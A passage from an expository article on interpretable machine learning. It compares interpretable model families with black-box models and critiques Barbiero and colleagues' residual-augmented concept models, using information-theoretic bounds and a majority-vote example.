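The results for symbolic regression largely fit the theory of approximation and estimation error. It did exceptionally well on small datasets but worse relative to other methods as the number of cases grew. More training time did not help, and its formulas stayed short, so the researchers suspect that the method penalised complexity too heavily to capture finer patterns. A fixed limit on length protects against overfitting when data are scarce, but with enough data only the approximation error it causes remains.

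The researchers also tested the models on data unlike the training data. For numerical outcomes, they withheld a quarter of the range, such as the highest values, for testing. The lasso held up comparatively well, while decision trees and the lasso with squares and products fell in the rankings. The split into two kinds of error assumes that new cases resemble the old ones, so it does not account for this possible benefit of a simpler form.

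The comparison includes only methods that count as interpretable, so its rankings cannot show how much predictive performance a designer gives up by not using a black-box model. Kruschel and colleagues studied additive models in 2025 and, according to *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, found strong evidence against the presumed trade-off between performance and interpretability. They used fewer datasets than the comparison did. Their criteria for interpretability also gave decision trees an oddly low score, so their finding that additive models predict well is easier to accept than their ranking of models by interpretability.

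Singh and colleagues' tests on 65 datasets included a strong black box, TabPFN, a tabular foundation model (a neural network trained in advance on many tables). The four-leaf tree TinyDTDepth2 ranked well below it, and HingeEBM came close only with help from the component that its description omits. Ranks show only the order of the models, so a model could rank far behind while making only slightly larger errors. Even so, the strictest size limits clearly worsened predictions on most of these datasets.

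### Making up the loss with a residual

Barbiero and colleagues make the strongest recent claim against the trade-off. In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, they conclude that the trade-off is "an artefact of model design", because a model can be fully expressive and still keep the properties that make it interpretable.

They start by conceding that a model restricted to readable concepts may lose information. Let $Z$ be the full input, $C$ the concepts computed from it, $Y$ the outcome and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction of the best readable model. Then

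$$I(Y; \hat{Y}) \le I(Y; C) \le I(Y; Z)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Concepts cannot reveal more about the outcome than the input they come from, and a restricted way of combining them may lose more. In the majority problem, the 20 bits determine the outcome completely, which is 1 bit of information. Any three of the seven relevant bits reveal 0.24 of it, and a yes-or-no vote among those three reveals 0.19.

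To recover the rest, Barbiero and colleagues add a residual, which is a side channel that uses the full input. In the simplest version, the output is a sum:

$$f(z) = F(c(z); \theta) + r(z; \phi)$$

$F$ is the readable part and $r$ is an unrestricted network. Two conditions are meant to keep $r$ from spoiling $F$.

**Isolation** requires that the residual $r$ has no influence on how the readable part $F$ learns. Suppose a model identifies apples from the concepts "round" and "size", and its residual can also use texture. If texture is the easier clue and the two parts train together, the residual will soon fit the data and $F$ will stop learning. Under isolation, $F$ trains only on its own errors, and $r$ then learns to correct $F$'s output without changing $F$. Deleting $r$ after training leaves exactly the model that training $F$ alone would have produced.

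Consistency requires that changing a concept have the same effect on the full model's scores as on the readable part's. If setting "round" to zero lowers the readable part's score for "apple" by 0.5, it must lower the full model's score by 0.5 too. Otherwise the residual could cancel a user's correction.

Barbiero and colleagues tested the idea on small language models trained on children's stories, with 623 concepts and a vocabulary of 2,000 tokens. A model restricted to its concepts had more than ten times the perplexity of an ordinary one, where perplexity is roughly the number of tokens that remain plausible as the next one. Adding a residual closed most of that gap. Their design, which builds in isolation and encourages consistency during training, had the lowest perplexity of the four interpretable models. They attribute its advantage over a design like Steerling-8B to letting the residual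 reuse information about the concepts, which isolation makes harmless.

The concepts also kept more of their influence in the isolated design. In a model with an unconstrained residual, changing a concept had about a third of the effect it had in the model without a residual. In the isolated design, the effect was about twice as large as with the unconstrained residual, and was the same whether the residual was on or off. Turning a group of concepts fully on instead of off more than doubled the probability of the words associated with it.

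Barbiero and colleagues overstate these results when they summarise them as matching an ordinary model's performance, since their model closed only "most of the gap". Their model also had 6.0 million parameters, compared with 4.2 million for the ordinary one, and both are tiny by current standards. The experiments show that the design can work, but not how well it would work with a large vocabulary and a wide range of subjects.

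### Is a model with a residual fully explained?

When Barbiero and colleagues switched off the residual, their model's perplexity returned to roughly that of the concept-only model. The residual therefore produced most of the improvement over that model, and nobody has a readable explanation of what it does.

This follows from their inequality. If an output depends on the input only through the concepts, as they require, it cannot contain more information about the next word than the concepts do. If adding the residual recovers information that the concepts lack, the complete output must depend on the input through something other than the concepts, so the requirement can hold for $F$ but not for the prediction that a user receives.

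Suppose that $F$ is a vote among the first three bits in the majority problem, and that $r$ corrects it whenever it is wrong, so the complete model is always right. If the first two bits are 1 and the other five relevant bits are 0, the readable part predicts 1 because two of its three bits are 1, but the complete model outputs 0. The explanation describes $F$ exactly but supports the opposite answer. This happens in a quarter of all cases, and neither isolation nor consistency explains why the residual changed the prediction.

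HingeEBM has the same weakness. A reader who sees only the readable part of such a model gets a post hoc explanation, no matter how carefully the designer kept that part separate from the rest.

Isolation still has practical advantages. It guarantees that the designer can extract a readable model and that the residual has not weakened it. A program can run that model beside the complete one and flag every case where they disagree, so that a person can examine the case or rely on the readable prediction. The residual added a great deal in the language models, but it may add little where the readable part is already accurate, as additive models often are on tabular data, in which case the explanation will be nearly complete.

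A designer who uses a residual should therefore report the accuracy of the complete model, of the readable part alone, and of a comparable black box. The difference between the last two is the accuracy lost to the constraint, and adding a residual does not change it.
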